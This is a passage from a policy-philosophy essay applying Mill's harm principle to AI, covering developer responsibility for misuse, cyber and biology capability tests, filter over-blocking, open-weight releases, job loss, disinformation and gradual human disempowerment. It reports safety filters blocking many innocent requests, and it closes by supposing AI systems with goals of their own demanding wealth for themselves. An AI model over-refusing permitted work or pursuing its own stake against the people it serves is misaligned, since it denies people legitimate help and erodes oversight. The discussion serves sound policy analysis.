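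Mark Tunick defended a strict version of the harm-causation reading in 2024, and Ben Saunders replied to him in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*. Tunick relies on evidence that Mill gave in 1871 to a Royal Commission on the Contagious Diseases Acts, which restricted prostitutes to limit the spread of infection. Mill objected that the Acts targeted the women, although it was their clients who passed infections on to people who had not consented. Tunick concludes that the state may coerce only the proximate cause of a harm, the person whose free choice led directly to it. On this view, an AI developer would be in the same position as the women, because the attacker freely chooses to attack.

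Saunders answers that Mill objected only to singling the women out. Mill told the commission that he would rather the law examined the men, but that if it examined either sex, "certainly I should say both". He could not have said this if he had thought the law had no right to interfere with the women. His preference for examining the men has other explanations, such as his belief that the examinations degraded women more.

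Saunders finds three more cases in which Mill would act against someone other than the final wrongdoer:

- A person who instigates a political assassination may deserve punishment, if somebody then acts and there is "at least a probable connexion" between the two.
- A policeman deserves punishment for being drunk on duty, although any crimes he fails to stop are the work of criminals.
- In a letter of 1868, Mill wanted the law to pursue receivers of stolen goods more vigorously, because without them "there could be no professional or habitual thieves".

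An AI developer is more like the shopkeeper whom Mill would require to keep a register of poison sales than like the instigator, the receiver or the policeman. The shopkeeper sells a useful product to strangers and wishes nobody harm, whereas the instigator wants the crime to happen, the receiver deals in stolen goods, and the policeman has taken on a duty to protect the public. A defender of Tunick could reply that Mill treats trade as a social act, which society may regulate anyway. But that would also justify regulating AI companies, since most of them sell to the public.

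Saunders does not claim to have proved the harm-prevention reading. His evidence also fits a looser version of the harm-causation reading, which he takes from Samuel LaSelva. On that version, the state may restrict anyone whose conduct is part of the sequence of events that leads to the harm. The two readings differ over an outside security expert who has nothing to do with an attack but could help to stop it. Only the harm-prevention reading could allow the state to make the expert help.

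| Reading | Whom may the state restrict? | The developer of the attacker's model | The outside expert who won't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-causation, strict | The person whose free choice directly causes the harm | Usually not | Usually not |
| Harm-causation, extended | Anyone whose conduct is part of the sequence leading to the harm | Yes | No |
| Harm-prevention | Anyone, if restricting them prevents harm | Yes | Yes |

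A "yes" here means only that the state may consider whether a restriction would do more good than harm. Mill says that people may have to testify in court or rescue someone in danger, which suits the harm-prevention reading. But under that reading the state also has a reason to conscript the expert, and even to punish one harmless person to frighten others. Its supporters must rely on other principles to rule that out. For AI developers, the choice between the last two readings hardly matters, because both allow the state to consider restricting them. Only the strict reading would protect them, and Saunders has good evidence that Mill did not hold it.

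### Answering for another person's choice

Many people are part of the sequence of events that leads to an attack, including the company that supplied the attacker's electricity and the teacher who taught the attacker to program. Theorists of criminal law call this the problem of remote harms. Dennis Baker's *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* describes a remote harm as conduct that would be harmless except that it encourages someone else to commit a crime. His example is a beggar who sits quietly on a pavement. On one theory of policing, begging signals to criminals that nobody is watching the area, so a city that wants fewer robberies might arrest the beggar. Baker objects to punishing people merely for their influence on other people's criminal choices.

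Andreas von Hirsch (1996), in *Extending the Harm Principle*, treats this as a question of fair imputation, meaning when it is fair to hold one person responsible for what another later chooses to do. The first person must be involved in the later choice in a way that makes them answerable for it, such as by urging the other to commit the crime or endorsing it. Making the crime more likely isn't enough, because the law would then make everyone responsible for whatever the worst people might do with their work.

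It seems fair to hold a developer partly responsible for the harm if it advertises its model on a forum for thieves, or keeps serving a customer it knows is attacking hospitals. It would be unfair to blame a developer that sells a general-purpose model with sensible safeguards and knows only that some of its millions of customers must be criminals. The difficult case is a developer that releases a model without safeguards even though its own tests show that the model can break into company networks. This developer hasn't endorsed any attack, but it has knowingly given strangers the means to carry one out.

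The difficulty is greatest when the state wants to punish developers. Duff and Marshall note that criminal law censures people and should therefore apply only to wrongful conduct, whereas Mill was writing about every kind of coercion. The state can require a developer to test its model without accusing the developer of anyone's crime, so fair imputation limits such requirements less than it limits blame.

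Tort law, under which victims sue for damages, also used to be lenient towards people who made a crime possible. Judges often held that a stranger's deliberate crime broke the causal link between the defendant's carelessness and the victim's injury. American courts now tend to ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and whether the risk of such a crime was the reason the defendant's conduct counted as careless. A person who lends a gun to somebody obviously dangerous can be liable if that person shoots someone. In a well-known 1970 case, a court in Washington, D.C. held a landlord responsible for an attack on a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew of earlier crimes in the building and had let its security lapse.

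Legislatures can protect companies from liability for crimes committed with their products. A 2005 federal statute shields American gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, and the Supreme Court relied on it in 2025 to reject a claim by Mexico. Without such a law, a developer whose own tests found its model dangerous will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the crime. But a victim must still show that the model made a difference, and the threat of damages does little to deter a firm that could never pay them.

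### How much models help hackers

The case for restricting developers depends on how much their models add to the damage attackers could do with a search engine. If the models add nothing, a restriction would prevent no harm, and no reading of Mill would justify it. For hacking, the amount they add changed quickly in 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

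AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, this took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak point for the model to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. The institute published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December:

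| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The results also support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

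These figures measure what the models can do, which is more than the public can get them to do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Results were less dramatic in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category.

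Evidence of real attacks took longer to appear. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to other models. One of these tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

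The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools work faster than people and search more thoroughly, but they are noisy, so defenders who are watching can easily detect them. The lack of defenders in AISI's test therefore matters more. So far, AI seems mostly to have made known attacks easier and more common, but the test results suggest that it could soon do more.

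### How much models help with biological weapons

Nobody can run a realistic trial of a biological attack, so researchers test parts of the work with harmless materials. The largest public trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory, without a teacher, to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

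The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

But AI may still have helped. People with AI tended to get further through the work and did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these four differences was statistically significant. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range is wide partly because so few people finished. Even if AI had doubled the number who completed the central tasks, from five to ten, a trial of this size could not have ruled out chance.

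The trial ran from June to August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. A person planning an attack might also have more than eight weeks, more money, or some training. The results are therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the abilities of a virologist, but weak evidence about what an experienced person could do with a model from late 2026.

For newer models, the public has to rely mainly on the developers' own judgments. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this. When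 Anthropic assessed the earlier Mythos 5, it called the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the higher threshold for Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). These judgments are less reliable than a trial, because the company making them also wants to sell the model. But the company commits itself to expensive safeguards each time it admits that a model has reached a threshold, so it has little reason to exaggerate the danger.

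*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported developing biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the work, although no law required it to. The cases don't establish that any of the scientists intended to build a weapon, since research on how a disease spreads can also help people develop a vaccine.

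### Innocent users and defenders

A safeguard that stops attackers will stop some innocent people too. Suppose users send a model a million biology questions a week, and ten come from someone planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will also block about 10,000 innocent questions, or more than 1,000 for every dangerous one it blocks.

Anthropic seems to have found this burden too great. In August it changed Claude Fable 5's filter to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because the filter was stopping too many harmless ones (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In the example, the same cut would leave about 1,500 blocked questions a week. The model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used to cure or to kill, so the remaining burden fell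 mostly on scientists with legitimate reasons to ask.

A private company that declines to answer a question isn't coercing anybody, so the harm principle barely applies to Anthropic's filter. But a law requiring every developer to install one would restrict the scientists as well as the developers, and the state would need evidence that the filter prevented enough harm to justify the lost research. The laboratory trial gives only weak support for such a law, while the cyber results give stronger support for a similar rule about hacking.

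Vetting can reduce the burden. Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This is more restrictive than Mill's poison register, because Anthropic can turn applicants away. A refused laboratory can still use Fable or try another developer, but it would have no such alternative if a government agency decided for the whole industry.

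In cybersecurity, a restriction can also cause harm by hindering defenders, who need to find the same flaws as attackers. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in a single month. A patch protects everyone who installs it, which partly answers Huemer's fear that defence will always cost more than attack.

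Attackers may still have the advantage for a while. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised. A hospital may also take months to install a patch that an attacker can study the day it is released. These are reasons to give defenders access to a new model before everyone else, rather than to withhold it from both groups. If a developer gave defenders a three-month head start, its other customers would still get the model after that.

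### Open-weight models

Every measure discussed so far requires the developer to keep control of the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer watch for attacks, close an account, improve a filter that has failed or withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, run the model in private and pass it on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore describes the release of a highly capable hacking model as creating "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

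AISI compared leading open-weight models with closed ones in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese companies, performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt at one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

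GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one with similar hacking skills will appear between about March and June 2027, and nobody will be able to stop users from removing its safeguards. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April. But defenders would be unwise to count on having much longer.

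Open-weight models also do a lot of good. AISI notes that a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and keep using it unchanged even if the supplier loses interest. Safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. Classical liberals have a further reason to value these models, because people who hold their own copies do not depend on a few companies, or on a government that could put pressure on those companies.

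Mill's defence of free speech, which covered books defending tyrannicide, has some force for a research paper about a model. It has less for the model's weights, though a developer might argue that publishing them is also speech. A book has to persuade a reader, who must then act on it, whereas a person with a copy of the weights can simply tell the model to carry out an attack. In that respect weights are more like the poison than a book, except that a buyer can't make unlimited free copies of poison.

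The developer can't control the model after release, so any restriction has to come before. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the Chinese developer Moonshot did with material on cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The filtering doubled the failure rate but removed about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%.

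Filtering a model's training data doesn't restrict anyone's access to the model and leaves its other uses mostly intact, so it is easy to defend on liberal grounds. It is also harder to undo than a refusal, because removing a model's instructions to refuse doesn't give it knowledge it never had. But a model that is good at programming can work out much of what the filter removed. Filtering may do more to prevent biological misuse, where an attacker needs specialised facts that general skill can't easily replace. Someone with the right data could still try to train those facts back in.

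A legislature could also require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, and to wait if the tests reveal a serious danger that defenders have not had time to prepare for. Both measures pass the first step on the extended harm-causation reading as well as the harm-prevention reading. The second step is harder to pass, because a restriction on release has to prevent enough harm to outweigh what users lose. If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing a dangerous model, attackers could still download a similar one from China, so Americans would lose the domestic model and gain little safety.

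The argument for a national ban is therefore stronger when the country's own developers are ahead, because a ban would then delay when attackers first get such a model. American open-weight models are currently behind Chinese ones, so an agreement that included China would do more good than an American ban. Until such an agreement exists, spending money to help hospitals and power companies repair known weaknesses would protect them against attacks using any model, without restricting anyone.

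## Harms spread thinly over many people

When an attack disables a hospital's computers, somebody has harmed the hospital, even if the police never find out who. City air can damage people's lungs without any such culprit. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, gives the usual example of car exhaust. No single car emits enough to hurt anyone, but the exhaust of many cars can build up to an unhealthy level. Feinberg calls this accumulative harm, which many acts produce together though none does noticeable harm alone. Some of the most widely feared effects of AI, on jobs, public information and political power, may work similarly.

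### What the harm principle allows against smog

Suppose the air in a valley becomes unhealthy when nitrogen dioxide passes 40 micrograms per cubic metre. Each of 50,000 cars adds a thousandth of a microgram, so together they bring the level to 50. If one driver sells her car, the level falls to 49.999 and her neighbours cough as much as before. Since nobody is better off without her car, Bowen's definition of harm implies that her driving harmed nobody, and the same is true of every other driver.

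If the state may restrict only conduct that is harmful by itself, it cannot restrict the driving that causes the valley's smog. Andrew Kernohan therefore proposed a wider principle, quoted in *Liberty, Harm, and Health* (Meylan-Stevenson, 2025), that lets the state also regulate an activity that is "part of an accumulative activity which brings about harm to others". This resembles the extended harm-causation reading of Mill, except that the drivers contribute side by side, whereas an AI developer and an attacker contribute one after the other. Meylan-Stevenson prefers the harm-prevention reading, which would let the state require even a company that has not polluted to help clean the air.

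Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) offers a way to apply the harm principle to the drivers without changing it. If the smog causes one more asthma attack for every thousand cars, some car must trigger each attack. No driver knows whether it is hers, so each runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing an attack, and Mill accepts the probability of damage as a ground for interference. This argument works when the harm comes in noticeable steps, but less well when each extra car makes everyone's breathing worse by an amount too small to feel.

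Lawsuits are poorly suited to these harms. A woman with $2,000 in medical bills could in theory sue all 50,000 drivers for four cents each, but she would have to show that a particular driver's exhaust made a difference to her, which it didn't. Kernohan argues that individual rights fail for related reasons. They can justify protecting the public when one factory poisons one river, but not when a harm has thousands of sources, so he would have regulators protect people's interests instead.

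Courts have sometimes worked around the problem of proof. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over a drug that had given them cancer after their mothers took it in pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and after so many years the women couldn't tell whose product had harmed them. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. But those companies had all sold a product that was dangerous by itself, whereas an ordinary driver has done nothing careless.

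A rule made in advance would work better in the valley. If it required every car to have a device that cut its emissions by a quarter, the level would fall to 37.5 and the air would be safe. The rule would cost each driver a little and leave everyone free to drive. Feinberg thought legislators could also divide a permitted total among polluters, so that anyone who exceeded their share would wrong the others.

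Almost any activity adds a little to something that somebody dislikes, so Kernohan's principle could revive Harcourt's complaint that everyone can claim harm. A liberal who accepts the principle should ask for evidence that the combined effect injures people, that the conduct in question adds to it, and that a rule would reduce it. Car exhaust easily meets these requirements because officials can measure it at the tailpipe and in the air.

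### Losing work to AI

Competition also hurts people who never agreed to it. Mill observes that whoever succeeds in "an overcrowded profession, or in a competitive examination" gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Society still gives the losers no right to protection, because people in general do better when nobody holds back for fear of disappointing a rival. It interferes only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

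In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic that training an AI model on their books was lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for the piracy. The payment does not compensate the authors for any readers they may lose to books written by AI.

Philosophers disagree about why the losers of fair competition have no claim. Kogelmann and Carroll (2024), in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, say that nobody has harmed them. A pecuniary externality is a cost that reaches outsiders through prices, as when a new pizzeria takes an old one's customers. They are responding to Richard Endörfer, who argues that such losses can be severe enough to count as harms under Mill's principle. His example is Ann, who makes her living selling apples until a company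 opens a stall beside hers and sells good pears for less. Villagers are clearly harmed when a drug company poisons their river, and Endörfer sees no principled difference between them and Ann.

Kogelmann and Carroll reply that if every severe loss were a harm, Taylor Swift would harm millions of fans by retiring, and the state would have a reason to force her back on stage. They prefer Feinberg's definition, under which a harm must also violate a right. Ann cannot have a right to be free of competitors, because the pear company would have the same right and her own stall would violate it. She also cannot have a right to a successful business, because the state would then have to make people shop there or subsidise every firm that lost money.

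Ben Saunders, in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, thinks Mill did regard competitors' losses as harms. Mill uses them as an example of damage that doesn't justify interference, which would make no sense if they weren't damage. On this view, society has the authority to protect the losers but usually shouldn't use it. Saunders has the better reading of the text. The Swift example is also a weaker objection to his view than to Endörfer's because, as Kogelmann and Carroll report, Saunders doesn't think Mill treats every harm as a reason for coercion.

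In ordinary times, neither view justifies interfering with the pear company. But they lead to different conclusions if AI puts enormous numbers of people out of work. If losses through competition are never harms, that remains true when a million people suffer them. If they are harms that society tolerates because competition benefits people overall, society has to reconsider tolerating them when competition no longer does so.

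There is little sign of this so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from America's largest payroll company and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The Bank of Korea's figures show the same split between young and old, which makes the pattern harder to dismiss as peculiar to America, but neither source can isolate AI's effect.

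Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported a more reassuring result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect on pay or hours. Their estimates rule out an average effect of more than about 1%. But their data stop in 2024, and AI has improved a lot since. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Completing a project is only part of what a freelancer does, and firms take time to reorganise, so the score is better evidence of what employers could do with AI than of what they have done.

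People who defend competition usually assume that the losers can go elsewhere. Kogelmann and Carroll point out that losses caused by price changes tend to be temporary, because people move towards whatever now pays better. When quinoa became fashionable, its price rose from about $0.25 a pound in 2000 to around $4, then fell to about $0.60 by the end of 2014 as new farmers began to grow it. Similarly, Ann could go to work for the pear company, take a marketing job or retrain. But their claim that she will find other satisfying work applies "under normal labor market conditions", which exclude a recession or depression.

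If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply than people, conditions would not be normal. As economists sometimes point out, trade could still benefit both sides, because people would keep a comparative advantage in the work where they fall behind by the least. But this sets no lower limit on wages. If an AI system can keep a company's books for $1 an hour, a human bookkeeper can't charge much more. A writer for Mises Wire, a libertarian site, expects people to pay extra for things made by humans, as they already do with furniture and clothing. This could support many craftsmen, but their customers would still need a source of income.

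Although the two views of competition differ in theory, both would give the state reason to help people if AI caused mass unemployment, and neither singles out AI companies for punishment. On Saunders's view, society would have to ask whether free competition still served the general interest. Kogelmann and Carroll would still deny that the AI companies had harmed anyone. They argue that if people have a right to employment, the state owes them jobs, so the state would be violating that right, not the companies.

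Helping the people harmed would usually be better than banning the technology. Suppose AI costs workers $2 trillion a year in wages and gives customers and shareholders $3 trillion in gains. A ban would restore the wages but destroy the larger gains. A tax could in principle transfer $2 trillion of those gains to the workers and still leave customers and shareholders $1 trillion better off. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) favour transfers of this kind because a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, a difference market prices don't reflect.

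Taxes are coercive too, but Mill thought that people who receive society's protection owe a fair share of the cost of defending its members from injury. If mass unemployment counts as an injury, that duty could justify the tax. A believer in natural rights would object that the shareholders had violated nobody's rights. No transfer would restore the standing or sense of purpose people had found in their work.

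### False information

Mill would protect most false opinions. He argues in the second chapter of *On Liberty* that anyone who silences an opinion because it is false assumes they can't be mistaken. Even a mistaken opinion may contain part of the truth. If it contains none, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view. An official who deleted every false claim about vaccines might leave people with correct beliefs that they couldn't defend.

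Mill's protection of speech depends on the circumstances. He says that a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Saunders suggests that the rioters may not be responsible for what they do next, which would make the speaker the direct cause of the attack. Newspaper readers, by contrast, have time to think, and the dealer has time to reply.

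AI-generated articles and posts are mostly like the newspaper in Mill's corn-dealer example. But if someone used AI to forge a video of a stabbing and sent it to a crowd already gathered outside a mosque, the law could punish the sender on the same ground as the man who addresses the mob, however the video was made.

Mill was also thinking of people who believe what they say. He defends the freedom to discuss any doctrine "as a matter of ethical conviction", but when one government runs a thousand fake accounts, the supposed account holders don't exist and so have no convictions. A platform that deletes the accounts silences nobody, because the government can still publish the same claims under its own name, and readers lose only the false impression that a thousand people agree.

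On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned the accounts behind two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. They also ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently with local staff who didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

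OpenAI's account measures how widely the claims spread rather than how many people they persuaded, and it covers only campaigns that the company caught. It suggests that older methods, such as front organisations and planted articles, still mattered a great deal. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, has better data on what AI adds. It compares a Russian-backed news site's output before and after the site began using a language model. The model let the site publish more articles on more subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the old ones.

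Conversations with chatbots may persuade people more than articles do. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, had Americans talk to chatbots before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect of a typical campaign advertisement in earlier elections. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, and a real campaign would have to find voters willing to talk. Mill also wanted people to be free to change others' votes by argument. A liberal can object if the chatbot lies or pretends to be a neighbour, but not merely because it is persuasive.

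Fraud is easier to deal with because it has victims. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with several apparent colleagues, all of them deepfakes, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million. Even Rothbard, in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, would probably let the law act here. He thinks mere lying doesn't justify force, but he makes an exception for lies that break a contract to transfer property.

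Liberals disagree more about political impersonation. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it, said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. A federal regulator fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Rothbard's exception wouldn't cover the call because nobody lost property. Mill's broader idea of harm covers both Biden, whose voice Kramer copied, and any voter who stayed home because of the call. The state could punish the impersonation without deciding whether anyone's political opinions were true.

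A general decline in trust has no single victim. For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left many of them uncertain what to believe and deceived a smaller number. Those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. If fakes become common enough, a politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that the recording is fake. No single forgery creates this problem, but each one adds to it slightly.

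An inspector can measure a car's exhaust without asking what the driver thinks, but officials trying to limit falsehood in general would have to judge which statements were false, and Mill's argument about infallibility applies to each judgment. It is also unclear how much of the trust lost because of falsehoods is a harm. People who become warier of videos because more of them are fake are adjusting sensibly, and they are worse off mainly when they stop believing true ones.

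A liberal can therefore accept rules about where information comes from more easily than rules about what it says. A law could require a political chatbot to tell voters that it is a machine, much as Mill would let the law require a warning label on poison. Foreign governments would ignore such a law, but it would give platforms a reason to remove accounts without judging the opinions they post.

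### Losing influence gradually

People who have lost their jobs would need to keep enough political influence to get transfers. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues doubt that they would keep it. Their paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its institutions without the sudden seizure of power that most forecasts of such a loss describe.

The argument begins with why institutions serve people at all. People vote and choose what to buy, and institutions have never been able to run without people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even in a country without elections, a ruler who treats people badly enough loses revenue and may face a strike or a mutiny.

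If AI becomes cheaper and better than people in almost all these roles, a company will have good reason to replace its staff, because its rivals will do so if it doesn't. A ministry that lets AI draft its decisions will get them sooner, and a lonely man may find an AI companion easier to be with than his neighbours. Institutions will then depend less on people and so have less reason to serve them. These changes also reinforce one another. As wages fall, people will have less money to influence politics, while AI companies will have more and pay a growing share of the taxes, which gives the government good reason to listen to them. Citizens usually use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for a law against a bad employer, but this becomes difficult when all institutions are becoming less responsive to them.

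*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving while companies still needed many human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Recent progress makes this objection weaker than it would have been a few years ago.

A principle that covers only harmful conduct by individuals can't cover this danger, because the danger can arise without anyone doing anything harmful. Kernohan's version can cover it if losing political influence counts as a harm, which it probably should. A woman whose government no longer needs anything from her may still have a vote, but she has lost much of her protection against bad treatment. Similarly, Kernohan argued in *Liberty, Equality, and Cultural Oppression* (1998) that many small expressions of contempt could add up to a harm that a liberal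 state should try to prevent. The harm-prevention reading can also cover gradual disempowerment.

Deciding what the state should then restrict is much harder. Regulators know roughly how much nitrogen dioxide is dangerous, but nobody knows how much automation it would take to leave people powerless. The acts that would do the damage also make goods cheaper and services better. The valley's council has nothing to gain from smog, whereas a government might gain a great deal from no longer depending on its citizens.

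Classical liberals have long worried about that last problem. Near the end of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines that the railways, banks, universities and large companies have all become branches of the government. Everyone who wanted to get on in life would look to the state, and Mill says that even a free press and an elected legislature could not make such a country free "otherwise than in name". He also fears a bureaucracy so able that nobody outside it knows enough to criticise it. If a government had the best AI systems and the public did not, the situation would fit his description fairly well.

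His followers conclude that the state should not own or direct AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* opposes running AI's computing and power networks as regulated monopolies, and wants private owners, including users, to experiment with different arrangements. Mises Wire also sees monopoly as the real danger, and blames it on intellectual property law and on regulations that only large companies can afford to follow. On that view, a licence meant to keep AI under control could cause the concentration of power that its supporters fear.

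Goldstein and Salib put more faith in democratic government. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and the accumulation of capital, and predicted a crisis. They reply that wages are now far higher than in his time and political power is more widely spread, because markets and democratic governments adapted in ways nobody could have foreseen. Early winners also lost their position, as Standard Oil did when the American government broke it up after it had dominated its industry.

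The history is encouraging, but it doesn't fully rebut Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Factory owners in Marx's time needed workers, who could strike, and governments needed soldiers. If AI removed those needs, workers would lose the leverage that helped them win the reforms. Breaking up monopolies would not restore it, because a thousand competing companies could manage without human staff. Competition might even speed up the loss, since it forces each company to automate.

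Goldstein and Salib also explain why democratic leaders serve the public. Suppose a leader has $20 billion to spend on staying in power. A dictator who needs the loyalty of 200 officers can give each of them $100 million. A leader who needs five million votes could give each voter only $4,000, so schools and roads, which everyone can use, are a cheaper way to win support. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this would change in the far future. But their theory doesn't show that leaders will go on needing votes, and if AI could do the work of the 200 officers, a coup would need fewer accomplices.

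Another of their arguments concerns the origin of the vote. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the rich extended the vote because they feared revolution. A promise to pay higher taxes was not enough, since the rich could break it once the danger had passed, whereas the vote was hard to take back. If AI made revolution impossible, the rich would lose this reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology might also give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons, and that AI systems with goals of their own might press a government for redistribution. Neither answer is very comforting, because cheap and terrible weapons are the starting point of Huemer's case for surveillance, and AI systems that demanded a share of the wealth might demand it for themselves.

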